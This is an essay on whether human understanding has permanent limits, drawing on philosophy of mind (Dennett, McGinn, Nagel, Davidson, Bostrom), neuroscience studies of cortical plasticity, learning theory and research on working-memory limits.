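The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a different objection to the comparison with animals. Boudry (2019), in *Human intelligence*, recalls him arguing in a public debate that a dog will never find out whether there is a largest prime number, but will never wonder about it either. People can ask the question, then discuss and improve it. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett extended the argument with Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Library of Babel, which contains every possible book of a certain length. One of its books must be the best account of consciousness that anyone could give in short, grammatical English sentences. Dennett suggested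 that we could understand this book because we can understand each of its sentences.

One objection to Dennett's point is that someone can read every sentence of an advanced textbook without following it. Another is that even the best five-hundred-page account in English may not be good enough. His point is still strong, because a book can teach its reader new words and then use them to teach more, which a trainer can't do with a dog.

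The philosopher Uriah Kriegel turned the point into a general principle in 2003. He holds that a question is defined by its set of possible answers. Bevandić's undergraduate thesis, *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (2017), illustrates this with the question "What is John's weight?" You can understand the question without knowing the answer, as long as you know that "150 pounds" would be an answer and "yes" would not. If humans could not grasp any possible solution to the problem of consciousness, they could not fully understand the problem, and McGinn would be claiming to know that we can never solve a problem he cannot properly state.

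Demircioglu replies that understanding a question takes much less than this. Someone who can count only to ten and has never heard of pounds can still understand a question about John's weight. He also points out that some animal limits don't come from an inability to ask questions, such as a colour-blind animal's inability to see that a berry is red. If humans have limits like that, our ability to ask questions won't remove them.

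Even if Kriegel is right, his principle isn't enough to establish the universality thesis. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no cube of a positive whole number is the sum of two such cubes, and that the same holds for every higher power. A schoolchild can understand the question of whether he was right and both possible answers, yes and no. But the proof that he was right, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995, relies on concepts that mathematicians developed in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and Fermat had none of them. So a person can understand a question completely but lack the ideas that explain its answer.

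Fermat's case also counts against McGinn, since people did eventually acquire those ideas. Bevandić proposes the name "conceptual closure" for this temporary condition, in which our present concepts fall short but may grow. People in this condition would find it very hard to tell whether it was temporary or permanent. Three centuries of failure would have looked like good evidence that Fermat's problem was a mystery in Chomsky's sense.

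Dennett and Kriegel offer little on questions that nobody can ask. A dog is unaware that it can't understand prime numbers. If our position is like the dog's, we wouldn't notice our permanent blind spots, so they are probably not among the famous unsolved problems. Kriegel accepts that an evolved mind is unlikely to be "immune to all forms of principled ignorance". Boudry agrees that there may be questions we will never frame, but he thinks it arrogant to presume that there are, since we can say nothing about them.

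AI could change this by letting us point to something we don't understand. Demircioglu notes that we can ask about a property as long as we can pick it out, even if only as "the property that theoretical physicists call space-time". Similarly, a researcher who has located a pattern in a neural network can ask what it stands for without any idea of the answer. Unlike the dog, people would then know that they were missing something.

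### Is language a threshold or one more step?

Boudry asks us to imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and found small bands of hunter-gatherers without writing or mathematics. The visitors might well have reported that humans would never learn about bacteria or the curvature of space. Humans have since learned about both, though our biology has hardly changed. This is a good reason to distrust any inference from what a brain evolved to do to what it can understand. But it doesn't show that we can understand everything, because our past successes include only ideas we were able to understand.

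The visitors would also have studied chimpanzees, and a similar forecast about them would have been right. The obvious difference is language, though words and simple sentences are not wholly beyond apes. In the 1970s Herbert Terrace and colleagues taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky about 125 signs. His combinations averaged fewer than two signs and did not get longer as his vocabulary grew. Other apes did better at comprehension. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported in 1993 that Kanzi, a bonobo, responded correctly to 72% of 660 spoken requests, many of them odd and new to him, while a two-year-old girl managed 66%. But Kanzi did not go on to talk about whatever he liked, as the girl did. David and Ann Premack wrote that their chimpanzee Sarah, who could answer questions, never asked any.

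These results suggest a threshold, though apes come close to it. If crossing it gave humans a way of building any idea out of simpler ones, then the series from rat to monkey to human may end with us. Place-value notation is a precedent, since it can write every whole number and no later system can write more. But there could still be another threshold above the one we crossed.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel considers people with a permanent mental age of nine, who cannot come to understand Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism or Gödel's theorem. Unlike dogs, these people can talk, argue and ask why a compass needle points north, but they could not understand the true explanation. If everyone were like them, someone might speculate that the world contains things nobody could understand, and would be right. Nagel thinks we are probably in their position.

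Dennett's objection does not apply to these people, because they can ask questions. But Nagel stipulates that they can never learn, and we need to know what holds them back. If they only forget the start of a derivation before they reach the end, notes and a very patient teacher might get them through it, and the example would support Deutsch. It supports closure only if they would still fail with unlimited time and every kind of help, and Nagel gives no evidence that anyone with language is like that.

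In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the comparison with animals to minds above ours. He distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence is a mind that works like ours but faster, and collective superintelligence is a large group of minds that outperforms any existing one. Quality superintelligence would be at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, with thinking as far above ours in quality as ours is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Such a mind could grasp what McGinn infers, from the limits of monkeys, must be out of our reach.

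Bostrom has some evidence beyond the analogy. People can lack a particular mental ability while having normal general intelligence, which suggests that the ability depends on specialised circuits, not just general brainpower. There may be other useful circuits that no human has. Without circuits for language, we would be much like other apes, and a machine with equally important extra circuits might be as far ahead of us as we are of them.

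I find this persuasive about what machines might be able to do, but less so about what people could understand.

The neurologist Oliver Sacks could not recognise faces, but he understood the condition well enough to write about it. A person can lack a talent and still learn how it works. Lacking the circuits Bostrom describes would therefore close ideas to us only if we needed a talent in order to understand an explanation of it, as may be true of language.

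### Could we recognise thought that we cannot interpret?

We know that algebra is closed to dogs because we can do algebra. No one has yet identified a human limit in this way, by understanding something that humans cannot. If an AI were the first to do so, we would still have to recognise that it was thinking, and the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we could not recognise thought wholly alien to us.

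In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) attacked the idea that other cultures or periods organise the world by concepts with no counterparts in ours. He noticed that people who claim this tend to undermine their own claim. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that the Hopi language embodied a worldview too different to match up with English, but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

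Davidson ties concepts to language, so a being with wholly alien concepts would have a language we could not translate at all. To recognize its sounds as speech, we would have to suppose that the speaker has certain beliefs and intends to express them. But we probably couldn't attribute such detailed beliefs to a speaker without translating their words. If so, any evidence that we can't interpret an activity at all is equally good evidence that it isn't speech.

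An interpreter would not help. Davidson imagines that we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. If a Saturnian told us he was translating Plutonian, we would have to wonder whether we had translated him correctly.

Davidson admits that the short version of his argument comes close to simply declaring that every language must be translatable, so he also argues from the notion of truth. An alien set of concepts would have to produce statements that were largely true but untranslatable. But our grasp of what it is for a sentence to be true depends on being able to say in our own language what would make it true. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if snow is white. Without a translation, he thinks, we no longer know what we mean by calling the sentence true.

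Nagel considers this a form of idealism, the view that what exists depends on minds. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* states the thesis Nagel rejects as the claim that, necessarily, if something exists, then someone with mental capacities like ours could conceive that it exists. Nagel imagines a world of people who never develop mentally past the age of nine. A young Davidson among them could argue that no thought lies beyond what nine-year-olds can interpret, but he would be wrong if we existed somewhere in that world. Davidson's argument can establish at most that we would have no grounds for recognising wholly alien thought, not that such thought is impossible.

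Davidson also doesn't rule out a partial failure of translation. He thinks we can interpret other people only by assuming that they agree with us about most things, and that we can make sense of a disagreement only against that background. A chatbot that discusses cooking and tax law in ordinary English shares plenty of that background with us. It could still use some concept that we lack, though Davidson would say there is no clear line between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs.

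Davidson was concerned mainly with speech. Suppose a machine designs effective medicines for diseases nobody could treat, and no one can interpret the steps it takes to design them. Its success alone would not show that those steps amounted to thought. The immune system makes antibodies against viruses it has never met, by producing random variants and multiplying the ones that bind, and few people would say that it thinks. The case for thought would be stronger if the machine's skill carried over to unfamiliar diseases, if it noticed its mistakes, and if it changed its approach when we changed the goal.

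To see any of this as success, though, we have to know what the machine is trying to do. When we say that it is looking for a molecule to block a certain enzyme, and that it dropped one candidate for being toxic, we have begun to interpret it. If we could not interpret a system at all, it would look to us more like weather than like something succeeding at a task. So successful action cannot reveal the total failure of interpretation that Davidson had in mind, but it can reveal a partial one, in which we understand the machine's goal and many of its steps but not the idea that connects them.

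Researchers can also look inside the machine, which Davidson's interpreter could not do with a speaker. If they found a representation that the machine's designs depended on but couldn't interpret it, this would be better evidence than the designs' success alone that the machine was using an idea people did not have. It would not settle whether people could ever acquire that idea.

Two AIs could even provide a test of Davidson's Saturnian. Suppose one AI sends another a short message that no person can read, and the second can then solve a kind of problem it couldn't solve before, including cases unlike any in the message. That would be good evidence that something general had passed between them, and the evidence wouldn't depend on what either AI said about it. The message would have to be short because a very long one might just copy the weights behind the first AI's skill.

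## Is the brain built around one general learning algorithm?

Fodor and Bostrom both drew conclusions from how brains are built. If the mind is a set of specialised circuits, a mind with different circuits might have ideas that people cannot form. This would be less of a worry if most human abilities came from one general way of learning, because the brain could then wire itself for whatever it encountered. Neuroscientists have debated for decades whether the brain learns this way. They mostly discuss the cortex, a folded sheet of cells two to four millimetres thick that covers most of the human brain and carries out much of the processing for seeing, planning and speaking.

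### One circuit, repeated

In the 1950s the American neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle pushed fine electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. When an electrode went straight down, the cells it met all responded to the same kind of touch on roughly the same patch of skin. When it went in at a slant, the responses kept changing. Mountcastle concluded that the cortex consists of narrow vertical columns, and in 1978 he proposed that all columns carry out the same basic operation, whatever it is. If so, one area handles vision because its input comes from the eyes, and another controls the hand because its output goes to the hand's muscles.

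Early cell counts supported him. In 1980 A. J. Rockel and two colleagues counted the cells in a thin strip through the full depth of the cortex in mice, rats, cats, monkeys and people. They found about 110 in every area they examined except the primary visual cortex of monkeys and people, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, which had many more. Later counts found more variation. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues sorted nearly 24,000 cells from two distant areas of mouse cortex by the genes active in them. Inhibitory cells, which reduce activity in neighbouring cells, were mostly of the same types in both areas, but most types of excitatory cell occurred in only one. The areas of the cortex therefore look more like variations on one design than exact copies of one circuit.

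The AI writer Jacob Cannell built a theory of the whole mind on this idea in a 2015 essay. He described the brain as a universal learning machine, a computer that writes its own programs. It starts with a range of possible programs, a measure of reward, and a procedure that improves the programs with experience. According to Cannell, a baby is born with the learning and reward machinery, a rough wiring plan and a small library of simple circuits, including a first version of fear, and learns everything else, from recognising faces to logic. He suggested that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as a switchboard that connects parts of the cortex in different combinations for different tasks.

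Cannell also argues that the genome is too small to hold a detailed plan of the mind. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, or 6.2 billion bits, enough to specify at most one in every 160,000 of the 10^15 bits that the brain's synapses might store. This fits his claim that 99.999% of the adult mind comes from culture, but the information that the genome doesn't specify need not all come from culture, or even from learning. A few genetic instructions can produce the same wiring pattern millions of times, and chance decides some of the wiring. Foals, whose genome is no larger than ours, walk within hours of birth.

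Cannell argued against evolved modularity, a view he associated with the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby. They compare the mind to a Swiss army knife, with blades that evolved for particular jobs such as choosing a mate or catching cheats. Some of their evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason invented. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. Which must you turn over to test the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other"? The answer is D and 7, and usually fewer than a quarter of people get it. In a logically identical version, the cards stand for drinkers and show "beer", "cola", "25" and "16", and the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 18. About three-quarters of people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

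Cosmides reported in 1989 that people also did well with unfamiliar rules when they concerned a benefit that somebody had to earn. She inferred that the mind has a device for detecting cheats. Other psychologists think a lifetime of practice with permissions and promises explains the result equally well.

If Cannell is right, a piece of cortex should take on a new job when it receives new input, and healthy tissue should be able to relearn what damaged tissue did. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, some skills should appear before a child has had much chance to learn them, and it should be hard for other tissue to take over from a damaged part. But Cosmides and Tooby define their devices by function, not location in the brain, so an experiment that moves a function to a new place doesn't by itself refute them.

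### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

The best-known evidence for a general cortex comes from ferrets, which are born before the fibres carrying sensory signals reach the cortex. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* traces the method to Schneider's work on newborn hamsters. He destroyed part of the midbrain where many fibres from the eye normally end, and the surviving fibres grew elsewhere. In 1988 Mriganka Sur, Preston Garraghty and Anna Roe adapted this for ferrets. They also cut the fibres that bring sound to the auditory part of the thalamus, the relay station beneath the cortex. Fibres from the eye grew into that part of the thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex by its usual route.

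When the ferrets grew up, cells in their auditory cortex responded to light. Like cells in normal visual cortex, many preferred edges at a particular angle or movement in a particular direction. Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1992) reported in *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* that these cells responded more weakly than those in normal visual cortex and that each covered a larger part of the scene. Métin and Frost (1989), in *Visual responses of neurons in somatosensory cortex of hamsters*, sent fibres from the eye to the touch pathway and found that cells in the touch cortex also responded to light.

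In normal visual cortex, cells that prefer the same angle sit together, and the preferred angle changes steadily around points called pinwheel centres. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found such a map in the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets. The cells were as sharply tuned to angle as those in visual cortex, but the map was less regular, with 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in three normal animals. The new input had also made the long-range connections between cells more like those of visual cortex, though some of their original organisation remained.

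In the same year Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether the ferrets could use these signals. They rewired only one side of the brain and trained the animals to go to one spout for a reward after a sound and another after a light. Then they showed lights in the part of the visual field that sends signals only to the rewired side. The ferrets went to the "light" spout, so they apparently experienced the signal as something seen, though it reached them through auditory cortex. When the researchers destroyed that cortex, the ferrets' response to light collapsed, but they still responded to sound. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, but their vision was less sharp than vision through the normal pathway. Sur told Reuters that other areas could take over from a damaged visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice" (BioProcess Online, 2000).

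In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer say they think people have read far too much into such experiments. They count a brain area as reorganised only if it gets a new kind of input, performs a computation it doesn't perform in a normal brain, and thereby changes behaviour. In the ferrets, surgeons supplied the new input. The angle map was also new, but the ferrets didn't need it to go to a spout when a light came on. Makin and Krakauer conclude that auditory and visual cortex perform similar basic operations on whatever input they get, as Sur's team had also suggested.

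They slightly understate what the ferrets could do, since telling coarse stripes from fine ones takes more than detecting a light. Their explanation is also close to Mountcastle's, because if two areas already perform the same operations on different inputs, the cortex is fairly uniform, at least across the areas that first receive sensory input. Makin and Krakauer point out that nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked if the fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, which has a different structure.

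Without such surgery, cortex changes less. Stephen Lomber, Alex Meredith and others have studied deaf cats by cooling small areas of the brain to switch them off temporarily. Cooling one higher auditory area prevents cats that can hear from locating sounds on the opposite side. In deaf cats, cooling the same area stopped them from locating things they saw, so the area was still used for locating things, but its main input had changed. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on the deaf cats' vision. Cooling a visual area abolished the visual response in both deaf and hearing cats, so the auditory cortex could not replace that visual area.

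### Grammar in the visual cortex

Locating a sound is similar to locating something by sight, but understanding a sentence is very different from seeing, so it would be more surprising if visual cortex could help with language. In *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults*, Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2011) scanned sighted people and people born blind while they listened to five kinds of recording and held each in memory: sentences; lists of unconnected words; sentences with made-up words such as "florp" in place of the nouns, verbs and adjectives; lists of made-up words; and speech played backwards.

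Three areas in the left visual cortex of the blind participants were most active during sentences, as language areas are in sighted people. They responded more to real words than to made-up ones, and more to anything with the grammar of a sentence than to a list. If these areas had just responded more to harder tasks, they should have been least active during sentences, which were the easiest to remember. Participants got 82% of the sentence trials right, against 72% for lists of made-up words. The sample was small, with seven or eight blind people for each area.

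Later work supports the finding. Lane, Kanjlia and colleagues (2015), in *"Visual" Cortex of Congenitally Blind Adults Responds to Syntactic Movement*, found a response to sentences in which a phrase appears away from its usual position, as "the book" does in "the book that the girl read". *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* cites several studies in which the response grew with the complexity of the language. This adaptation has a time limit, however. In *A Sensitive Period for Language in the Visual Cortex* (Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 2011), people blind from birth showed the preference for sentences over backwards speech, but people who lost their sight later did not.

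Activity in a brain area doesn't prove that the person relies on it, so researchers usually test this by disrupting the area with magnetic pulses through the skull. In one experiment, pulses over the visual cortex doubled blind people's mistakes in reading Braille. Makin and Krakauer reply that the pulses affect connected areas too. They also find it suspicious that the pulses did more harm there than over the touch area for the reading hand. A case that Roy Hamilton and colleagues described in 2000 is harder to dismiss. After a stroke damaged the visual cortex on both sides, a woman blind from birth could still feel the dots but could no longer read Braille.

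It is less clear what the area contributes. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that early visual areas in blind people responded to spoken words, but that their activity carried little information about fine differences in meaning. *Neuronal populations in the occipital cortex of the blind* found activity there that followed the rhythm of intelligible speech, which suggests that part of the response is to sound. The change may also have an ordinary cause. *Visual cortex recruitment during language processing in blind individuals* attributes it to Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between cells that are active together.

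Elsewhere in blind people's visual cortex, areas tend to keep their usual functions. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* describes an area that responds to visible motion in sighted people and to felt or heard motion in blind people. Makin and Krakauer describe a similar area for body parts, which responds when blind people explore the shape of a hand by touch. They also point to children who had dense cataracts from birth and gained sight through surgery, some as late as age twelve. The children could see something right away and were even fooled by a classic visual illusion, so their visual cortex had not lost its capacity for vision. Their sight often stays blurred for life, though, so the years without visual input had done some harm.

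### Seeing by touch and by echo

Sensory-substitution devices test whether an adult brain can use a sense in a way it did not evolve to. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues fitted a dental chair with 400 small vibrating points that reproduced a television camera's picture on a blind person's back. After many hours of practice, people could recognise a telephone or a face and often felt that the object was in front of them rather than on their skin. These results depended partly on people moving the camera themselves.

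Later versions use a grid of electrodes on the tongue. In *Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness*, blind people and blindfolded sighted people learned to recognise shapes with the grid. Afterwards, only the blind group showed activity in visual cortex, in a pattern much like that of sighted people telling shapes apart by eye.

Some blind people sense their surroundings without a device by clicking their tongues and listening for the echoes. In 2011 Lore Thaler, Stephen Arnott and Melvyn Goodale played two expert echolocators recordings of outdoor sounds and clicks, some with the faint echoes and some without. The echoes raised activity in the experts' primary visual cortex but not in their auditory cortex. Two sighted people who heard the same recordings showed no such difference. In 2024 Liam Norman, Tom Hartley and Thaler reported that ten weeks of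 training produced responses to echoes in the primary visual cortex of sighted adults too. Ten weeks is probably too short to grow many new long-distance pathways, so this result fits Makin and Krakauer's view that practice strengthens connections most people already have better than it fits the idea that hearing takes over the visual cortex.

### What experience does not move

Faces, places, the hand and the tongue each have their own area of cortex, in much the same position from one person to the next. That is odd if any part of the cortex could take on any function. Cannell argues that an area's function depends on its inputs, so visual cortex is visual because the fibres from the eyes arrive there. Reading shows that he could be right. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for us to have evolved a brain area for it, yet readers of different scripts all use an area in almost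 the same place. In 2016 Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. The area's connections at five predicted where the response to words would appear, so consistent wiring can explain why a learned skill ends up in much the same place in different people.

The layout is also hard to change later. The best-known evidence that it can change comes from Tim Pons and colleagues, who studied monkeys that had lost all feeling in one arm years earlier. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* recounts that signals from the face had "invaded" the arm's whole territory in the cortex, a strip 10 to 14 millimetres long. But in 2025 Hunter Schone, Makin and colleagues published scans of three people taken before an arm amputation and up to five years after it. When these people tried to move their missing fingers, the scans showed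 that the map of the hand had changed little and that the lip area had not expanded into it. Evidently, a territory can respond to the face and still keep its map of the hand.

A general learner should have its best chance of recovering when damage comes early in life, but Makin and Krakauer note that most children who have a stroke around birth are left with lifelong difficulties. Language is a partial exception, since some children who lose the left hemisphere's language areas learn to speak normally using the right. Even these children rely on the matching areas of the right hemisphere, which play some part in language in most people anyway. In 2000 Martha Farah and colleagues described a boy who had suffered damage to both sides of his visual system when he was one day old. At sixteen, despite years of practice and plenty of healthy cortex, he still could not recognise faces, though he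 was much better with objects.

Even so, healthy brains may need experience to build their face areas. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues raised monkeys without letting them see a face, and reported in 2017 that the animals looked at hands instead and never developed the usual patches of cortex for faces. But Yoichi Sugita had reported in 2008 that monkeys raised in a similar way preferred pictures of faces the first time they saw any. The two findings are hard to reconcile. Perhaps a monkey is born with a weak preference for faces that directs its attention, and learning then builds the face areas.

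The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that human infants likewise start with core knowledge, a few built-in systems for objects, number, places and other people. In 2009 Véronique Izard, Spelke and colleagues played strings of four or twelve syllables to newborns about two days old and showed them pictures of four or twelve shapes. The babies looked longer when the numbers matched, so they had connected the number of sounds with the number of shapes before they could have learned to count. Some other claims of this kind have not survived. Early studies suggested that infants prefer a puppet that helps another to one that hinders it, but infants chose the helper only about half the time when 37 laboratories repeated the test, in results published in 2025.

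The evidence fits a cortex of similar circuits, each with built-in biases and connections that limit what it can easily learn. Cannell was too sweeping, since babies start with more than he allowed and healthy cortex often can't make up for what a child has lost. But the brain also seems more flexible than Cosmides and Tooby's account allows, because reading develops in the same place in everyone and visual cortex can become involved in grammar.

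### No learner is good at everything

Mathematically, no learner can avoid having some built-in bias. In the 1990s David Wolpert, partly with William Macready, proved the no-free-lunch theorems. Three mushrooms, A, B and C, can illustrate the idea. Each is either edible or not, which gives eight possible worlds. A learner finds out whether A and B are edible and has to guess whether C is. The "copier" guesses that C is the same as B, and the "contrarian" guesses the opposite.

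| A | B | C | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight worlds, and no other rule would do better. Once a learner knows whether A and B are edible, two worlds remain, one where C is edible and one where it isn't, and any guess about C is right in exactly one of them. So a learner that does better than chance in some worlds must do worse in others.

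This average treats all eight worlds as equally likely, but in reality they aren't. If the three mushrooms grow in one clump, C will usually be like B. If that happens nine times out of ten, the copier is right 90% of the time and the contrarian 10%. Cosmides and Tooby are therefore right that a learner with no built-in expectations would learn nothing. But the expectations can be very broad, such as that neighbouring things tend to be alike or that simple patterns are more common than complicated ones, and they need not be about cheats or mates.

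In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that relies on one broad expectation, that simpler explanations are more likely. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, and halves the weight it gives a program for each extra bit of length. If the data come from any computable rule, the learner makes only a limited number of mistakes before it predicts well, and fewer if the rule is simpler. No machine can run this method exactly, because that would require determining which programs never finish. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2023 that real neural networks have a milder preference for simplicity, and that this helps to explain why one design can work on many kinds of data. "General" can thus mean "good at the problems that arise in a structured world", which is closer to what Hassabis claimed in his exchange with LeCun than to what LeCun denied.

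A learner's biases also don't determine what it can understand. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins asked people to sort eight shapes into two groups of four by trial and error. The shapes differed in size, colour and form. People quickly learned to sort by colour alone. In the hardest arrangement, changing any one feature moved a shape to the other group, and people mostly had to memorise the groups. Yet one sentence describes this arrangement: if "large", "black" and "triangular" each count as one point, the shapes with an odd number of points go together. Someone who has heard that rule can sort all eight shapes without training.

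### From learning to see to understanding everything

The ferrets' auditory cortex learned to process visual input without the ferrets understanding how. People can't explain most of what their own cortex does either. A child learns to see depth without knowing how, and the blind volunteers whose visual cortex responded to grammar could not have written down the rules it was responding to. The rewiring and blindness studies did not test whether anyone could explain what the cortex had learned to do.

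If the shared circuit were enough for explanation, other mammals should be able to explain things too, since they have much the same circuit. Cannell writes that in theory a small universal learner is as general as one the size of a planet. Taken literally, this would make a dog a universal learner that lacks only time and memory, but it seems unlikely that any amount of either would let a dog learn algebra. Size may be part of the explanation, since a dog has about half a billion cells in its cortex and a person has about 16 billion. It can't be the whole explanation, because the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion and, as far as anyone knows, can't do algebra either.

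The layered mammalian cortex may not be necessary for clever behaviour. Crows solve some problems about as well as apes do, though their forebrain lacks the six layers of our cortex. In 2025 Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues reported that the cells that form sensory circuits arise at different places and times in bird embryos than in mammal embryos, so the similar circuits apparently evolved more than once.

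People must therefore have something besides a cortex that learns, which lets them explain stars and prime numbers. Language is the obvious candidate, along with the habit of passing on what others have worked out. If the brain uses a general learning algorithm, it is easier to believe that there is no limit to what this addition lets people understand, because they would not need a new inborn circuit for each new subject. But people could have such an algorithm and still lack something else needed for some forms of reasoning, as dogs do.

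## How far do memory and speed limit what people can grasp, and can tools lift the limit?

People may have too little working memory, the store that holds the start of a sentence while you read its end. Miller (1956) made the best-known early estimate of its size, about seven items, in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. Cowan (2001) argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* that seven is too high, because people in memory tests rehearse the items and join them into groups. When an experiment prevents this, they hold an average of about four chunks, which are groups of items that memory holds as one unit. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but four chunks to someone who recognises each group.

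People can hold four or five colours in mind but only one or two shaded cubes. Psychologists also disagree about what the limit applies to. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) asked people to remember lists of words and found that their wrong answers were nearly always other words from the same list. They had remembered the words but not their positions, so he concluded that the limit applies to the links between items. Cowan (2022) reanalysed the data in *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory* and found signs of a limit on the words too. A limit on links matters more for understanding, because people can get around a limit on items by writing them down.

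### Four variables at once

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues tested how many linked variables people can reason about. They recruited 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading graphs. Each problem showed a bar graph of made-up results, and participants had to complete a sentence so that it described the graph correctly. The graphs showed interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the others.

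Suppose a bakery asks customers to rate 16 kinds of cake, each fresh or frozen, chocolate or carrot, iced or plain, and rich or low-fat. These invented numbers show how many points higher customers rate the fresh version than the frozen one.

| Kind of cake | Chocolate | Carrot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, iced | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Rich, plain | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Low-fat, iced | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Low-fat, plain | 3 | 2 | 1 |

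Freshness matters more for chocolate cakes than for carrot cakes, which is a two-way interaction. This gap between the flavours is larger when the cakes are iced, which is a three-way interaction. Icing widens the gap by 3 points in rich cakes but only 1 in low-fat cakes, which is a four-way interaction. If the bakery averages the rows for rich and low-fat cakes, it will conclude that icing widens the gap by 2 points, which is wrong for both.

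In an extreme case, leaving out one variable makes the others useless for predicting the outcome. For example, a customer might buy a cake only if it has an odd number of the four features fresh, chocolate, iced and rich. If you know about any three of the features, you can't tell whether he will buy it, because the fourth determines whether the total is odd or even.

Halford and his colleagues compared each four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems that had about as much text and as many bars. People were significantly slower and less accurate on the four-way problems, and on five-way problems they did no better than chance. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) quotes participants who said "I kept losing information" and "I just lost track". In a University of Queensland (2005) press release, Halford warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task by leaving something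 out, and so make the wrong decision.

Du and Sun (2022) gave the same kind of task to 86 students in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*. Their counts work out at 84% correct for pairs of three-way interactions and 72% for single four-way interactions, so people can often manage four variables after some practice. The fourth variable made the problems harder even though the graph and text stayed on the screen until the students answered. A notebook that only stores information would not have removed the difficulty, because the students had nothing to memorise.

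A notebook for working things out would have helped. With the 16 ratings on paper, anyone can subtract them in pairs to get eight differences, subtract those in pairs to get four, and continue until one number is left. That takes 15 subtractions of two numbers each, and a five-way interaction takes 31. To predict the odd customer's answer, you can go through the features one by one and switch your prediction each time the cake has that feature. Any computation can be broken into steps that combine two things at a time, which is why Turing's clerk needs to see only a few squares.

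People can therefore do the calculation despite limited working memory, but that limit may keep them from understanding the result. Someone who has done the 31 subtractions knows how strong the five-way interaction is but may be unable to explain what it means for the bakery.

### What chunking can and cannot do

People usually get round the limit by making their chunks bigger. Miller described how a person can learn a number for each possible group of three binary digits, so that 101001110 becomes 5, 1, 6. After practising with larger groups, a colleague of his could repeat forty binary digits without a mistake.

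LeCun used chess to show how little people can hold in mind, but chess also shows that training can help them hold more. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed three players positions from real games, each with about 25 pieces, for five seconds at a time. On their first attempt, a master placed about 16 pieces correctly from memory, a good club player about eight and a beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the beginner. Fernand Gobet and Simon later pooled more studies and found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

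The master's memory was no larger in general, but he saw a castled king and the pawns in front of it as one thing because he had seen them together in many games. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns. Training on digits is just as specific. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon described a student and keen runner who learned to repeat 79 digits by treating groups of them as running times. When they gave him letters instead, he could repeat about six.

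Chunking depends on recurring patterns. A person can give every group of three binary digits its own label because there are only eight. Groups of 16 need 65,536 labels, which is within the range of what a chess master stores, but groups of 30 need more than a billion. So even after a lifetime of practice, four chunks can hold about 64 bits of a patternless string. Chunks can hold more when they encode real chess positions, because most arrangements of the pieces never come up and need no labels.

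Building up such a store also takes years. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.2 billion words in fifty years. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 5,000 times that much reading. If a concept became natural only after that much experience, nobody could learn it through practice, and people would need a shorter route, such as a definition.

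Notation can combine several items into one chunk. James Clerk Maxwell set out his theory of electromagnetism in 1865 in twenty equations. Twenty years later Oliver Heaviside reduced them to four by using one symbol, instead of three components, for a quantity with a size and a direction. But chunks hide what they contain. *Planning Following Stroke* uses the example of velocity, which is distance divided by time. A driver can treat it as a single number on a dial, but the dial doesn't show how the speed would change if the same journey took longer. To work that out, the driver has to go back to distance and time.

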